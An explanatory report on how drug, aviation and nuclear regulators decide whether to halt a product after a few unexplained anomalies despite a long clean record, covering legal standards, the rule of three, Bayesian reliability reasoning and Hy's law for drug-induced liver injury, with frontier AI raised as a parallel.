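# How regulators weigh small unexplained anomalies against a long record of success: drugs, aerospace, nuclear power and frontier AI

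## The decision regulators face and the powers they have

On April 13, 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that clinics pause use of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. By then, Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) reported six cases of a rare and severe blood clot combined with a low count of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. That was fewer than one case per million doses, and nobody had yet established whether the vaccine had caused the clots.

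Safety regulators must decide what to do when a product that has behaved as predicted through thousands of tests, flights, doses or operating hours produces a few results that nobody can explain. They can let it continue, restrict it or stop it, and they usually have to choose before anyone has found the cause. Drug, aviation and nuclear regulators have made such choices under written rules for decades. Governments now face a similar choice over frontier AI models (the most capable AI systems at a given time), for which the United States still had no federal licensing law in late 2026.

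### What counts as an anomaly

An anomaly is an observation that the accepted explanation or calculation did not predict and that has no confirmed cause.

When a defect is known, engineers understand what is wrong and argue about how serious it is and how quickly to fix it. For reactors under construction, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a "deviation" as a departure from the technical or quality requirements in documents such as the plant's safety analysis. A deviation becomes a "defect" if an evaluation finds that it could create a substantial safety hazard. In either case, an inspector can compare the part with a written requirement, but an anomaly may not break any requirement, because nobody thought to write one that covers it.

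Random variation is scatter that the accepted account already predicts. If a type of valve fails on average once in a thousand uses, one failure in a thousand uses is expected. Among several million vaccinated people, some would have an ordinary blood clot in any given fortnight even without the vaccine.

When an odd result first appears, though, regulators can rarely tell what it means. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen that makes cattle gain weight on less feed, causes cancer, and US law allowed it in cattle only if an approved test found no residue in the meat. From 1962 the FDA checked carcasses with its approved test and found no residue when farmers kept to the permitted dose and stopped it 48 hours before slaughter. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture tried a different and apparently more sensitive method and detected small amounts in beef livers. A later study, which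 used radioactively tagged implants, found residues 120 days after implantation. In *Hess & Clark, Division of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration*, Judge Leventhal (1974) recounted the manufacturers' argument that impurities in the specially made tagged implants had produced the residues. The FDA disagreed, but the exact composition of the residues remained in dispute. After a decade of clean results, the new finding could have been a hazard, a harmless trace or an artifact of the method.

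### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can make two errors: halting a safe product (a false alarm) or letting a dangerous one continue (a missed warning). Without new information, reducing the chance of one error increases the chance of the other.

A false alarm hurts the maker first. The National Institutes of Health guide *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) warns that an FDA order to stop a trial can significantly lengthen a drug's development and raise its cost, and that small companies are affected most. Patients may also lose access to a drug that was helping them, people wait longer for a vaccine during an epidemic, and a utility whose reactor is shut down has to buy electricity elsewhere.

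A missed warning can injure or kill people who take the drug, board the aircraft or live near the reactor. Most of them have no part in the decision and no way of learning that an anomaly exists. The maker may also lose money through lawsuits and lost business, but only later and only if the danger was real, so it has a standing reason to hope that an anomaly is harmless. Regulators have to guard against a bias toward too much caution, because critics can name the victims of a missed warning, while the family of someone who died waiting for a delayed drug usually never connects the death to the delay.

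US law differs by field on whether a regulator may consider the cost of a false alarm, and for drugs it requires the FDA to do so. Leventhal wrote that most drugs are somewhat unsafe, so the FDA must usually judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh the drawbacks of its restricted use. Since 2012, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *New drugs* record, Congress has also required the FDA to use a structured framework for weighing benefit against risk when it approves new drugs.

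In nuclear law, by contrast, the governing standard is "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider economic cost when it defines that standard or enforces it at a particular plant. According to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, a summary of the ruling, the court added that adequate protection does not necessarily mean zero risk and that the term's meaning is not self-evident. The NRC therefore still has to judge how much protection is adequate, and an outsider may suspect that cost sometimes influences that judgment.

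### What each agency approves

| Regulator | What it approves | Main evidence | European counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Trials of a new drug in people, then its sale | Laboratory and animal tests before trials begin; clinical trials before sale | European Medicines Agency, which advises the European Commission on approvals |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The design of an aircraft type | The maker's analyses, ground tests and flight tests, checked against airworthiness standards | European Union Aviation Safety Agency |
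| NRC | Construction and operation of a reactor | Calculations of how the plant would behave in an accident, backed by experiments | No single body; national regulators such as France's ASNR and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation |

The form an anomaly takes depends largely on the kind of evidence a regulator uses. A drug regulator counts illnesses in people. The NRC can't test hundreds of reactor cores until they melt to measure a failure rate, so it relies on calculation, and its anomalies tend to be measurements that differ from predicted values.

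NASA, the US space agency, both operates its flights and approves them. When a part behaves strangely on one mission, the managers who decide whether the next one may go are also responsible for the schedule. NASA's decisions are useful evidence about how engineers treat anomalies, but no independent regulator had to agree to them.

### The legal tests for stopping

The FDA has the most freedom to act before a drug reaches the market. A company that wants to test a drug in people files an investigational new drug application, which the FDA has 30 days to review. During that review or at any point in the trials, the agency can impose a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends some or all of the studies. According to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, no new volunteers may receive the drug during a hold, and those already in an ongoing study are expected to stop taking it unless the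 FDA specifically lets them continue for their own safety.

Under section 312.42 of the drug regulations, the grounds for a hold include an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury" and an application that does not contain enough information for the FDA to assess the risk. The FDA gives as an example of the second a product whose impurities the company has not characterized well enough to show whether they are hazardous. The second ground is especially useful for unexplained anomalies because the FDA can stop a trial without first showing that the anomaly is dangerous.

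The FDA can also impose a hold quickly, by telephone if necessary, but it must give written reasons within 30 days. Officials normally try to settle the matter with the company first, though they may skip that step if patients face an immediate and serious risk. In the earliest phase of trials, the risk test for ending the whole trial program is the same as for a hold, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. But before ending a program, the FDA must ordinarily send the company a proposal and give it a chance to respond.

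The FAA's main instrument is the airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, change, restrict or ground an aircraft type. Under part 39 of the aviation regulations (eCFR, *Airworthiness Directives*), the agency issues one when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that others of the same type design are likely to have or develop it. Each flight of a noncompliant aircraft is a separate violation. An operator may use a different remedy or deadline if it provides an acceptable level of safety and the responsible FAA manager approves it.

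A Corrective Action Review Board within the FAA determines whether an unsafe condition exists, according to the agency's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. The FAA then typically publishes a proposed rule before the final one, though it can also adopt a final rule first and take comments afterward, a procedure it describes on a companion page.

An unexplained anomaly is hard to judge under this test. Part 39 has no equivalent of the FDA's lack-of-information ground, so the FAA has to find that something is unsafe. It must also judge whether the problem will appear elsewhere, which is hard without some idea of the cause. A badly drilled hole may be confined to one airframe, while a flaw in the drawings could affect every aircraft built from them. Still, part 39 does not require a confirmed root cause, meaning an underlying fault that investigators have established by evidence. The FAA can also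 gather missing facts by reinspecting a civil aircraft or engine, which the statute allows at any time, according to the GPO (the government's publishing office).

In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a reactor's operating license requires a "definitive finding" that operation will provide adequate protection. Once a plant is running, the NRC can order its owner to change or cease operation. Anyone affected by the order normally has 20 days to request a hearing. Under the procedural rules in the eCFR, the NRC can make the order effective immediately if it states its reasons and finds either that public health, safety or interest requires this or that the underlying violation was willful. Neither condition includes a probability or a number of anomalous readings.

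Much of the regulation around that standard is now changing. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 to speed up licensing. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), in a letter of September 18, counted 27 NRC rulemakings under the order, affecting 47 regulations, and asked the agency to demonstrate that the revised framework would still provide adequate protection. A week earlier, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) described a proposed rewrite of licensing and oversight rules for existing and new plants.

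Two of the changes directly concern records and anomalies. An October 2026 rule lets applicants for commercial reactors use test data from the Energy and War Departments' demonstration reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reported that applicants must still show compliance and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. This requirement is important because one reactor's record supports another only to the extent that the two are alike.

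In November the NRC announced that it would limit its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to novel and safety-significant issues. The committee will still review "emerging safety issues", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), so an anomaly at a familiar plant could still reach it if someone first recognizes the anomaly as significant.

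### How the burden of proof shifts

Before approval, makers must resolve doubts about their products. The appeals court in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration* held that a drug's sponsor must demonstrate its safety and effectiveness, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) the FDA may refuse a drug just because the safety tests were inadequate. Applicants to the FAA and the NRC must also show that their designs comply.

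Even so, the maker can contest what an odd result means. In *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, Judge Robinson (1979) described a dispute over a flea drug for dogs that the company wanted to sell without a veterinarian's order. In one study, eight dogs received four times the recommended dose twice a week for ten weeks, and one of them vomited. An FDA director called this an obvious sign of poisoning. The company's experts answered that in any kennel some dog will vomit sooner or later. The court did not decide whether the vomiting was an anomaly or random variation. It held only that the FDA had not conclusively shown that the study failed to support the company's case.

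After a drug is approved, the regulator has to act first. According to eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, the FDA must offer the maker a hearing. Its two main safety grounds for withdrawal are that the drug is "unsafe" or that new evidence, taken together with the old, reveals that the drug is "not shown to be safe."

The words "not shown to be safe", read alone, seem to leave the burden of proof on the maker forever, and the FDA argued for something close to that in the DES case. On April 27, 1973, eleven days after its commissioner received the tracer results, the FDA withdrew approval of the implants without a hearing. It also stated that it had no reason to believe the implants were a public health hazard. The court set the withdrawal order aside.

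On Leventhal's reading the burden moves in stages. The FDA must first produce new evidence and show how it undermines the earlier finding of safety. Only then must the manufacturer come forward with adequate tests. For DES, that meant the FDA had to show that the residues came from the implants, and that residues of that composition, in those amounts, presented some potential hazard. An unexplained residue was not enough to shift the burden. The FDA did not have to prove that the meat was dangerous, but it needed some evidence connecting the anomaly to harm. (This was an animal-drug case, though the wording of the human-drug rule is nearly the same.)

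There is a decent argument for requiring stronger evidence from regulators once a product is approved. Approval is a finding based on evidence, and if any strange test result could cancel it, no product would stay approved for long. The argument against is that the regulator knows little more the day after approval than the day before, yet needs much stronger evidence to act. The maker also often holds the data that would explain the anomaly.

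If the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately, with a hearing afterward. Otherwise, withdrawal can be slow. Citeline's *Amylyx's ALS Pledge Vs. FDA's Obscure Withdrawal Authority* described the FDA's power to withdraw a drug for lack of effectiveness as little used and potentially time-consuming. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that studied the FDA as a possible model for AI regulation, found that the agency's ability to act drops significantly once a drug is on sale.

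Partly for this reason, regulators often request action before ordering it. Under the withdrawal rule, the FDA may tell a company that a potential problem is serious enough that the drug should be taken off the market, and invite it to give up its hearing and remove the drug voluntarily. Similarly, the CDC and the FDA recommended the vaccine pause of April 2021 rather than ordering it, so they did not have to meet the legal test for revoking a license with six cases as evidence.

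## What a long record of success can and cannot show

When a product behaves oddly, its maker will usually point to a record of thousands of uses with nobody hurt. How reassuring this record is depends on the number of uses and on how rare failures have to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails with the same unknown probability p on every use, and no use affects another. It then has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n uses without failing. To see how bad the product could be, find the value of p at which a clean record would be a real surprise, turning up only 5% of the time:

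(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n uses without a failure, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for any n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a particular operation.

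A thousand uses without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000. To rule out a side effect that affects one person in a million, a company would have to give its drug to about three million people and see no cases. The blood clots that led to the vaccine pause of April 2021 were about that rare among the reported doses, so no trial of a practical size could have ruled them out.

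The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate, because a perfect product and a mediocre one that has been lucky get the same 3/n.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from any single cause. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that a large aircraft should have fewer than one accident per 10 million hours, and that about 100 different failure conditions could each cause one, so each condition is allowed a hundredth of the total rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

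By the rule of three, demonstrating the target through testing would take three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 1,000 would take about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that should fail on only one in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years, on average, to produce a single failure. They also examined ways engineers might hope to avoid such a long test. One is to measure how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, and extend the trend. For one program from an earlier experiment, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make it reliable enough, and that the last of these would take about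 340,000 years of testing to appear.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But the teams may make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers who assumed independence could test them for a century, most likely see no joint failure, and overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Some evidence supports this worry. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

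Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove a claim of extreme reliability but can never prove one. An odd result can therefore be much more informative than another thousand successes.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If the assessor starts out knowing nothing, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failure. After a billion failure-free hours, the chance of another billion is only 50%. More confidence requires other evidence, such as the success of earlier products built by the same methods. That evidence doesn't help much, because ten successes in ten projects still leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next project will fall short.

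### What prior evidence can add

Regulators approve such systems anyway. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Western aviation regulators ask the maker to show that it followed good development practice, rather than to give a probability of failure from design faults, including software bugs. British nuclear guidelines at the time of Littlewood and Strigini's paper instead capped the reliability that anyone could assume for safety-critical software at one failure in 10,000 demands.

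Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to give such decisions a sounder basis. The assessor states a few beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that this software has no dangerous fault," and then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the operating record. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can defend a full set of these in detail.

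Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, wrote the chance of surviving n flights as

P(no fault) + P(fault) × (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the chance of failure on each flight if there is a fault. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't, because software without a fault never fails however long it runs. Careful development can therefore support a claim about an aircraft's whole life in a way that testing can't. Test flights help with the second term, though there may be only about 1,000 of them before certification, against 100 million or more flights over the life of a successful type. Rushby and colleagues' answer was that a certifier initially needs confidence only in, say, the first six months of a small fleet. If those go well, they become evidence for the next six.

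Bishop and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to calculate that an assessor who starts out 90% sure that a system has no fault can, after a clean period, be about 94% sure of no mishap over a future period five times as long. By the classical calculation, self-driving cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as the average American driver. Someone already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than that would need 69 million.

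These gains are useful, but most of the confidence comes from what the assessor believed before seeing the record. To be 95% sure of safe operation for 100 times as long as the existing record, the assessor has to begin about 95% sure that there is no fault. The method can justify the next step in a gradual rollout, but even with it, a few thousand flights can't show that the failure rate is as low as one in a billion hours.

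It also usually assumes that each use is an independent test. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, pointed to earlier results in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if successes may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, a sufficiently cautious assessor should become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate. This is because a system that is not quite adequate could also produce a long run of successes if its results are correlated.

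*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also warned that cautious 95% bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and argued that it is better to be "candid than conservative". A regulator who treats the 95% bound of 3/n as the expected failure rate will overestimate the harm from almost every new product and halt too many of them. It is better to base the decision on an honest estimate of the chance that something is wrong.

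### How one anomaly changes the odds

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 products have a hidden flaw that makes them fail once in 10,000 uses on average, and the other 99,000 never fail. If every product is used 1,000 times, about 905 of the flawed ones will get through without a failure, along with all the sound ones. The chance that a product with a clean record is flawed is then 905 out of 99,905, or 0.91%, only slightly lower than the 1% chance before the 1,000 uses.

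Now suppose the product shows an anomaly that half of flawed products would show at some point, but only one in 200 sound ones would. The anomaly is 100 times as probable if the product is flawed as if it is sound, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Among the products with clean records, about 452 flawed ones and 495 sound ones would show the anomaly, so the chance that this product is flawed is now 48%.

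The answer depends heavily on the likelihood ratio and on the length of the record:

| Likelihood ratio of the anomaly | Chance of a flaw after 1,000 clean uses | After 10,000 | After 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 0.91% | 0.37% | 0.007% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.74% | 0.014% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 3.6% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 48% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 79% | 6.4% |

An anomaly with a ratio of 2 should barely matter. Many anomalies have ratios this low because the ratio is capped by how often sound products show the same thing. If one sound product in five would show it, the ratio can't be more than 5, however alarming the result looks. In the flea-drug dispute, the company's experts were in effect arguing that one dog's vomiting had a ratio close to 1.

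The number of places where an anomaly could have appeared also matters. If engineers take 1,000 readings, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of looking odd in a sound product, at least one will look odd 63% of the time. Someone who picks out that reading afterward and calls it a one-in-1,000 event has exaggerated the evidence enormously. (The opposite mistake is to explain away several anomalies one at a time. Two independent anomalies with a ratio of 10 each are as strong as a single one with a ratio of 100.)

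A long record can outweigh an anomaly. In this example, about 46,000 clean uses cancel a ratio of 100. But this works only if the flaw would have caused a failure in that many uses. If the flaw causes failure once in a million uses, 50,000 clean ones reduce the odds of a flaw by only 5%.

### When to halt

Let q be the chance of a flaw, L the harm that a halt would avoid if there is one, and C the cost of halting. A regulator who wants to keep the expected loss as low as possible should halt if

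q × L > C

Suppose that L is 100 and C is 10, measured in the same unit. After a clean record of 1,000 uses, the expected harm from continuing is 0.91, far below C. An anomaly with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the expected harm to 8.4, which is still below C. A ratio of 100 raises it to 48, so the regulator should halt even though the product is slightly more likely to be sound than flawed. Halting becomes the better choice when the ratio exceeds about 12.

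L includes only harm that the halt would prevent. If doctors could avoid most of the danger by not giving a drug to one group of patients, L is much smaller when a complete halt is compared with that restriction than with taking no action. C includes the maker's losses and harm to people who go without the product, but not costs that the law excludes, as the NRC's adequate-protection standard does.

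People disagree about whether a large disaster deserves more weight than its expected loss. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper about very unlikely catastrophes, avoids the dispute by noting that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss on either view. The expected loss, q × L, is therefore a minimum, and a regulator who is averse to disasters will halt sooner than one who considers only q × L.

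Regulators can usually wait for more information instead of halting or continuing for good. That information is worth at most the expected loss from the best decision now, minus the expected loss if the regulator knew the truth. After the anomaly with a ratio of 100, the best decision is to halt, with a loss of 10. A regulator who knew the truth would halt only in the 48% of cases with a flaw, for an expected loss of 4.8. A conclusive investigation is therefore worth doing only if the total loss from it, including losses while it runs, is less than 5.2. Before the anomaly, the limit would have been only 0.8. Information is most valuable when q × L is close to C, because it is then most likely to change the decision.

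The same rule applies during the investigation, with L and C counted only for those weeks. A short halt often does much less harm than a permanent one, and regulators can reverse it, unlike a death, so a temporary halt is reasonable in many cases where a permanent one isn't.

Continuing to use a product and watching for problems is a poor way to learn whether it has a flaw. Another 1,000 clean uses would reduce the chance of a flaw from 48% to about 45%. A clean result from a single test aimed at the suspected flaw would reduce it from 48% to about 9%, if the test detects the flaw 90% of the time and gives a false positive for 5% of sound products.

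### A record covers only its own conditions

All of this assumes that future uses resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that when people speak of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert reliability in one environment into reliability in another. Ord and colleagues give the example of a search routine in Java's standard library that programmers used for nine years before someone found a bug in it. The routine failed only on very large lists, so successful searches of shorter lists were no evidence that it would work on longer ones.

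When a system's operating conditions change, the usual responses are to count its old record in full or to discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) instead uses conservative Bayesian inference to estimate how much the old record should count. In its example, a self-driving car has driven through a city's winter and now faces summer there with the same software. Dangerous conditions made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor was 90% sure that summer was no worse. Even then, 1,000 clean winter scenarios were worth only about 120 summer ones, and additional winter driving helped less and less.

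Exactly how much the earlier record counts in the new setting depends on the paper's assumptions, but this was a favorable case because the same car moved to an apparently easier setting. A record should count for less when conditions become harsher, as with space shuttle launches in cold weather or AI models whose users behave differently from their testers.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

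Where testing can't reach the required level, regulators rely on a predictive model, and then the weak point may be the calculation. Ord and colleagues started from a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

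Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, 1,000 times the report's own figure of one in a billion. Making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total risk, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Errors can be in the theory, in how people apply it, or in the arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 NASA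 lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

If a report's figure for an ordinary risk is in doubt, the true risk could be higher or lower. But when the stated probability is one in a billion, nearly any alternative is higher because there is almost no room below it. One objection to this argument is that some doubt always remains, so it would forbid everything. Ord and colleagues replied that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, and that the remaining doubt is acceptable if it is small enough for the stakes.

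Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, applied similar reasoning to newly certified systems. If an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and thinks it could fail once in 1,000 if that claim is wrong, a cautious estimate of the chance of failure on the next use is about one in 100,000. Claiming at most one failure in a trillion uses, at the same 99% confidence, would not improve that estimate. In another of their examples, an assessor who was 80% sure of a failure rate below one in 100,000 needed 1,000 accident-free uses to believe even in a rate of one in 10,000.

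A weaker claim helps if it would still hold when the main one failed. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) considers a hypothetical in which 90% of new airliner types have an accident once in ten million flights, while the other 10% have one in every 100. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of about one in 1,000. If separate evidence showed that even the bad types had an accident no more than once in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000. This is a good reason for regulators to want backup systems and second analyses that would be unnecessary if the main calculation were certain to be right.

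An anomaly is evidence against the calculation that failed to predict it, even if it did no damage. In the earlier example, the report's argument had one chance in 1,000 of being flawed. If someone then observes a harmless effect that is 100 times more likely with a flawed argument than with a sound one, the chance of a flaw rises to about 9%. If a flawed argument still means one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe rises from about one in a million to one in 11,000.

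## How few cases count as a warning: the rules in drug safety

When an unusual illness appears in a trial, drug regulators usually know roughly how often it occurs in people who aren't taking the drug, though they almost never know its likelihood ratio. They use this background rate to set in advance how many cases should count as a warning. A single case is enough for some illnesses, while even a dozen cases of others can't be interpreted without a control group.

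### From one case to a group comparison

A company running a US drug trial must send the FDA a safety report on any suspected reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Section 312.32 of the drug regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, gives the company 15 days after deciding that a case qualifies, or 7 days after first hearing of a fatal or life-threatening one. "Unexpected" means that the investigator brochure, the company's summary of what it knows about the drug, doesn't list the reaction at that severity or in that detail. If the brochure lists only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue counts as unexpected.

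The company also needs some evidence that the drug caused the event. How much depends on the event:

| Kind of event | Example | Enough to require a report |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon, and strongly associated with drugs | Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe blistering of the skin | A single case |
| Uncommon in the people taking the drug, but not usually associated with drugs | Tendon rupture | One or more cases |
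| Common in the trial population anyway | Heart attacks in elderly patients | A higher rate than in a control group |

*New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011) explains that a single case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome meets the test, but a single heart attack in an elderly patient does not. Few people develop the syndrome without having taken a drug, while heart attacks are common among old people anyway, so only the case of the syndrome has a high likelihood ratio. Under "one or more" in the middle row, the company must judge whether the first tendon rupture is enough.

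Side effects are hardest to detect when they are also common without the drug. Suppose 2,000 elderly patients take a drug, 2,000 take a placebo, and the expected number of heart attacks in each group is 20 if the drug has no effect. A drug that raised the risk by half would cause 10 more. But even with a harmless drug, the groups would differ by 10 or more in over a tenth of such trials. A doctor looking at one patient could not tell whether the drug had caused the heart attack, a problem that later mattered for the painkiller rofecoxib.

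The FDA adopted these tests in 2010 partly because companies had been sending it too many reports. In the Federal Register (2010), it warned that reports of events with little apparent connection to the drug may have complicated or delayed its detection of real signals. A low reporting threshold can therefore cause missed warnings as well as false alarms. Still, DIA Global Forum's *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide* notes that few events can be tied to a drug from one or a handful of occurrences.

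For the rest, someone has to compare groups, which means unblinding the data, or finding out who received the drug. This can bias a trial if the people running it learn the results. In December 2025 the FDA replaced its 2012 guidance. According to the Federal Register (2025), the final version revises the recommended group analyses so that companies have less need to unblind their data, and adds advice for small programs and rare diseases. One way to avoid unblinding is to watch the combined total. In the example above, the two groups together should have about 40 heart attacks, and a drug that doubled the risk would raise the total to about 60. A separate team could then check who took the drug.

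A safety report doesn't stop a trial, and under section 312.32, filing one is not an admission that the company's drug caused the harm. Companies therefore risk less by reporting early.

### Hy's law

Liver injury was the most common single reason for withdrawing drugs over safety in the 50 years before FDA issued *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), guidance it still lists as final. Most of the drugs withdrawn for liver injury had caused death or the need for a transplant in 1 in 10,000 patients or fewer. By the rule of three, a company would need to study about 30,000 patients without seeing a case to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, but companies typically study 1,000 to 3,000.

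So the FDA looks for a milder injury that is about ten times as common. The physician Hyman Zimmerman had observed that when a drug damaged liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice, between 10% and 50% of patients died of liver failure. The FDA's version of this observation, known as Hy's law, has three parts:

1. More patients on the drug than in the control group have blood levels of ALT or AST, enzymes that leak from injured liver cells, at least three times the upper limit of normal.
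2. One or more of these patients also have more than twice the normal limit of bilirubin, a pigment that the liver clears from the blood, without early signs of a blocked bile flow (a raised level of a third enzyme, alkaline phosphatase).
3. Doctors can find no other explanation, such as viral hepatitis or another drug.

Raised liver enzymes alone do not reliably predict severe liver injury. Tacrine raised them in as many as half of patients without causing severe injury, because most livers adapt to mild injury. Bilirubin is more informative because its level reflects how well the liver is working. A healthy liver can clear far more bilirubin than it needs to, so by the time the level rises, the liver has lost much of that spare capacity. In large Spanish and Swedish studies, about 10% of patients whose drug-induced liver injury had raised their bilirubin this way died or needed a transplant.

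The 10% figure lets a company set the same upper limit on the rate of severe injury with a tenth of the patients it would otherwise need. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none becomes a Hy's law case, the rate of such cases is, with 95% confidence, no more than 1 in 1,000, and the rate of severe injury should be no more than a tenth of that, or 1 in 10,000. But this limit depends on the 10% figure holding for a new drug, and on patients having taken the drug for long enough. The anticoagulant ximelagatran caused no excess of raised liver enzymes in short trials after joint surgery, but 7.6% of patients had raised enzymes in trials lasting more than 35 days.

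The FDA calls one Hy's law case worrisome and two highly predictive of severe injury in wider use. Its guidance describes what happened to several drugs with such cases:

| Drug | Patients exposed in trials | Hy's law cases | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilevalol (blood pressure) | About 1,000 | 2 | Not approved in the US; a study in Portugal found fatal liver injury |
| Bromfenac (pain) | 1,195 in long-term trials | 2 | Approved for short-term use in 1997; liver failure in about 1 in 10,000 users; withdrawn in 1998 |
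| Troglitazone (diabetes) | 2,510 | 2 | Approved in 1997; many reports of liver failure; withdrawn in 2000 |
| Ximelagatran (blood clots) | About 7,000 | At least 13 | At least one death from liver injury; withdrawn in 2006 from the 22 countries that had approved it |

In 2009 the FDA knew of no drug that had Hy's law cases but then caused no severe liver injury in a larger population. This record is impressive, but less so than it sounds, because companies often abandon such drugs before a larger population takes them. Tasosartan, another blood pressure drug, had a single case. The FDA asked for a much larger trial database and the company abandoned the drug, so nobody found out whether the warning was false.

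Two cases are also much better evidence that a danger exists than of how large it is. For bromfenac, they implied a severe injury rate of about 1 in 6,000, but the 95% range runs from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 49,000. The third criterion, ruling out other causes, takes work but is necessary. In the long ximelagatran trials, 5 of 6,230 patients on the comparison treatment also had high enzymes and high bilirubin together, so the laboratory values alone would have produced false alarms. The FDA nevertheless wants companies to report a possible case before they have finished ruling out other causes.

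Correct warnings were not enough to make bromfenac or troglitazone safe. The FDA label limited bromfenac to 10 days of use, but doctors prescribed it to arthritis patients for much longer. Doctors received four letters urging caution with troglitazone and monthly liver tests, but mostly did not do the tests. Testing would have given only partial protection, because in 19 of 94 reported cases of liver failure, the patient went from normal results to irreversible injury in less than a month.

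### One possible case in 1,400 patients

On April 14, 2025, Pfizer ended development of danuglipron, a weight-loss pill. One participant without symptoms had a potential drug-induced liver injury, which resolved after they stopped taking the pill. More than 1,400 people had taken part in the drug's trials, and their overall rate of raised liver enzymes was in line with approved drugs of the same kind. Pfizer said it had reviewed all the data and recent input from regulators, but did not say whether the case met the Hy's law criteria.

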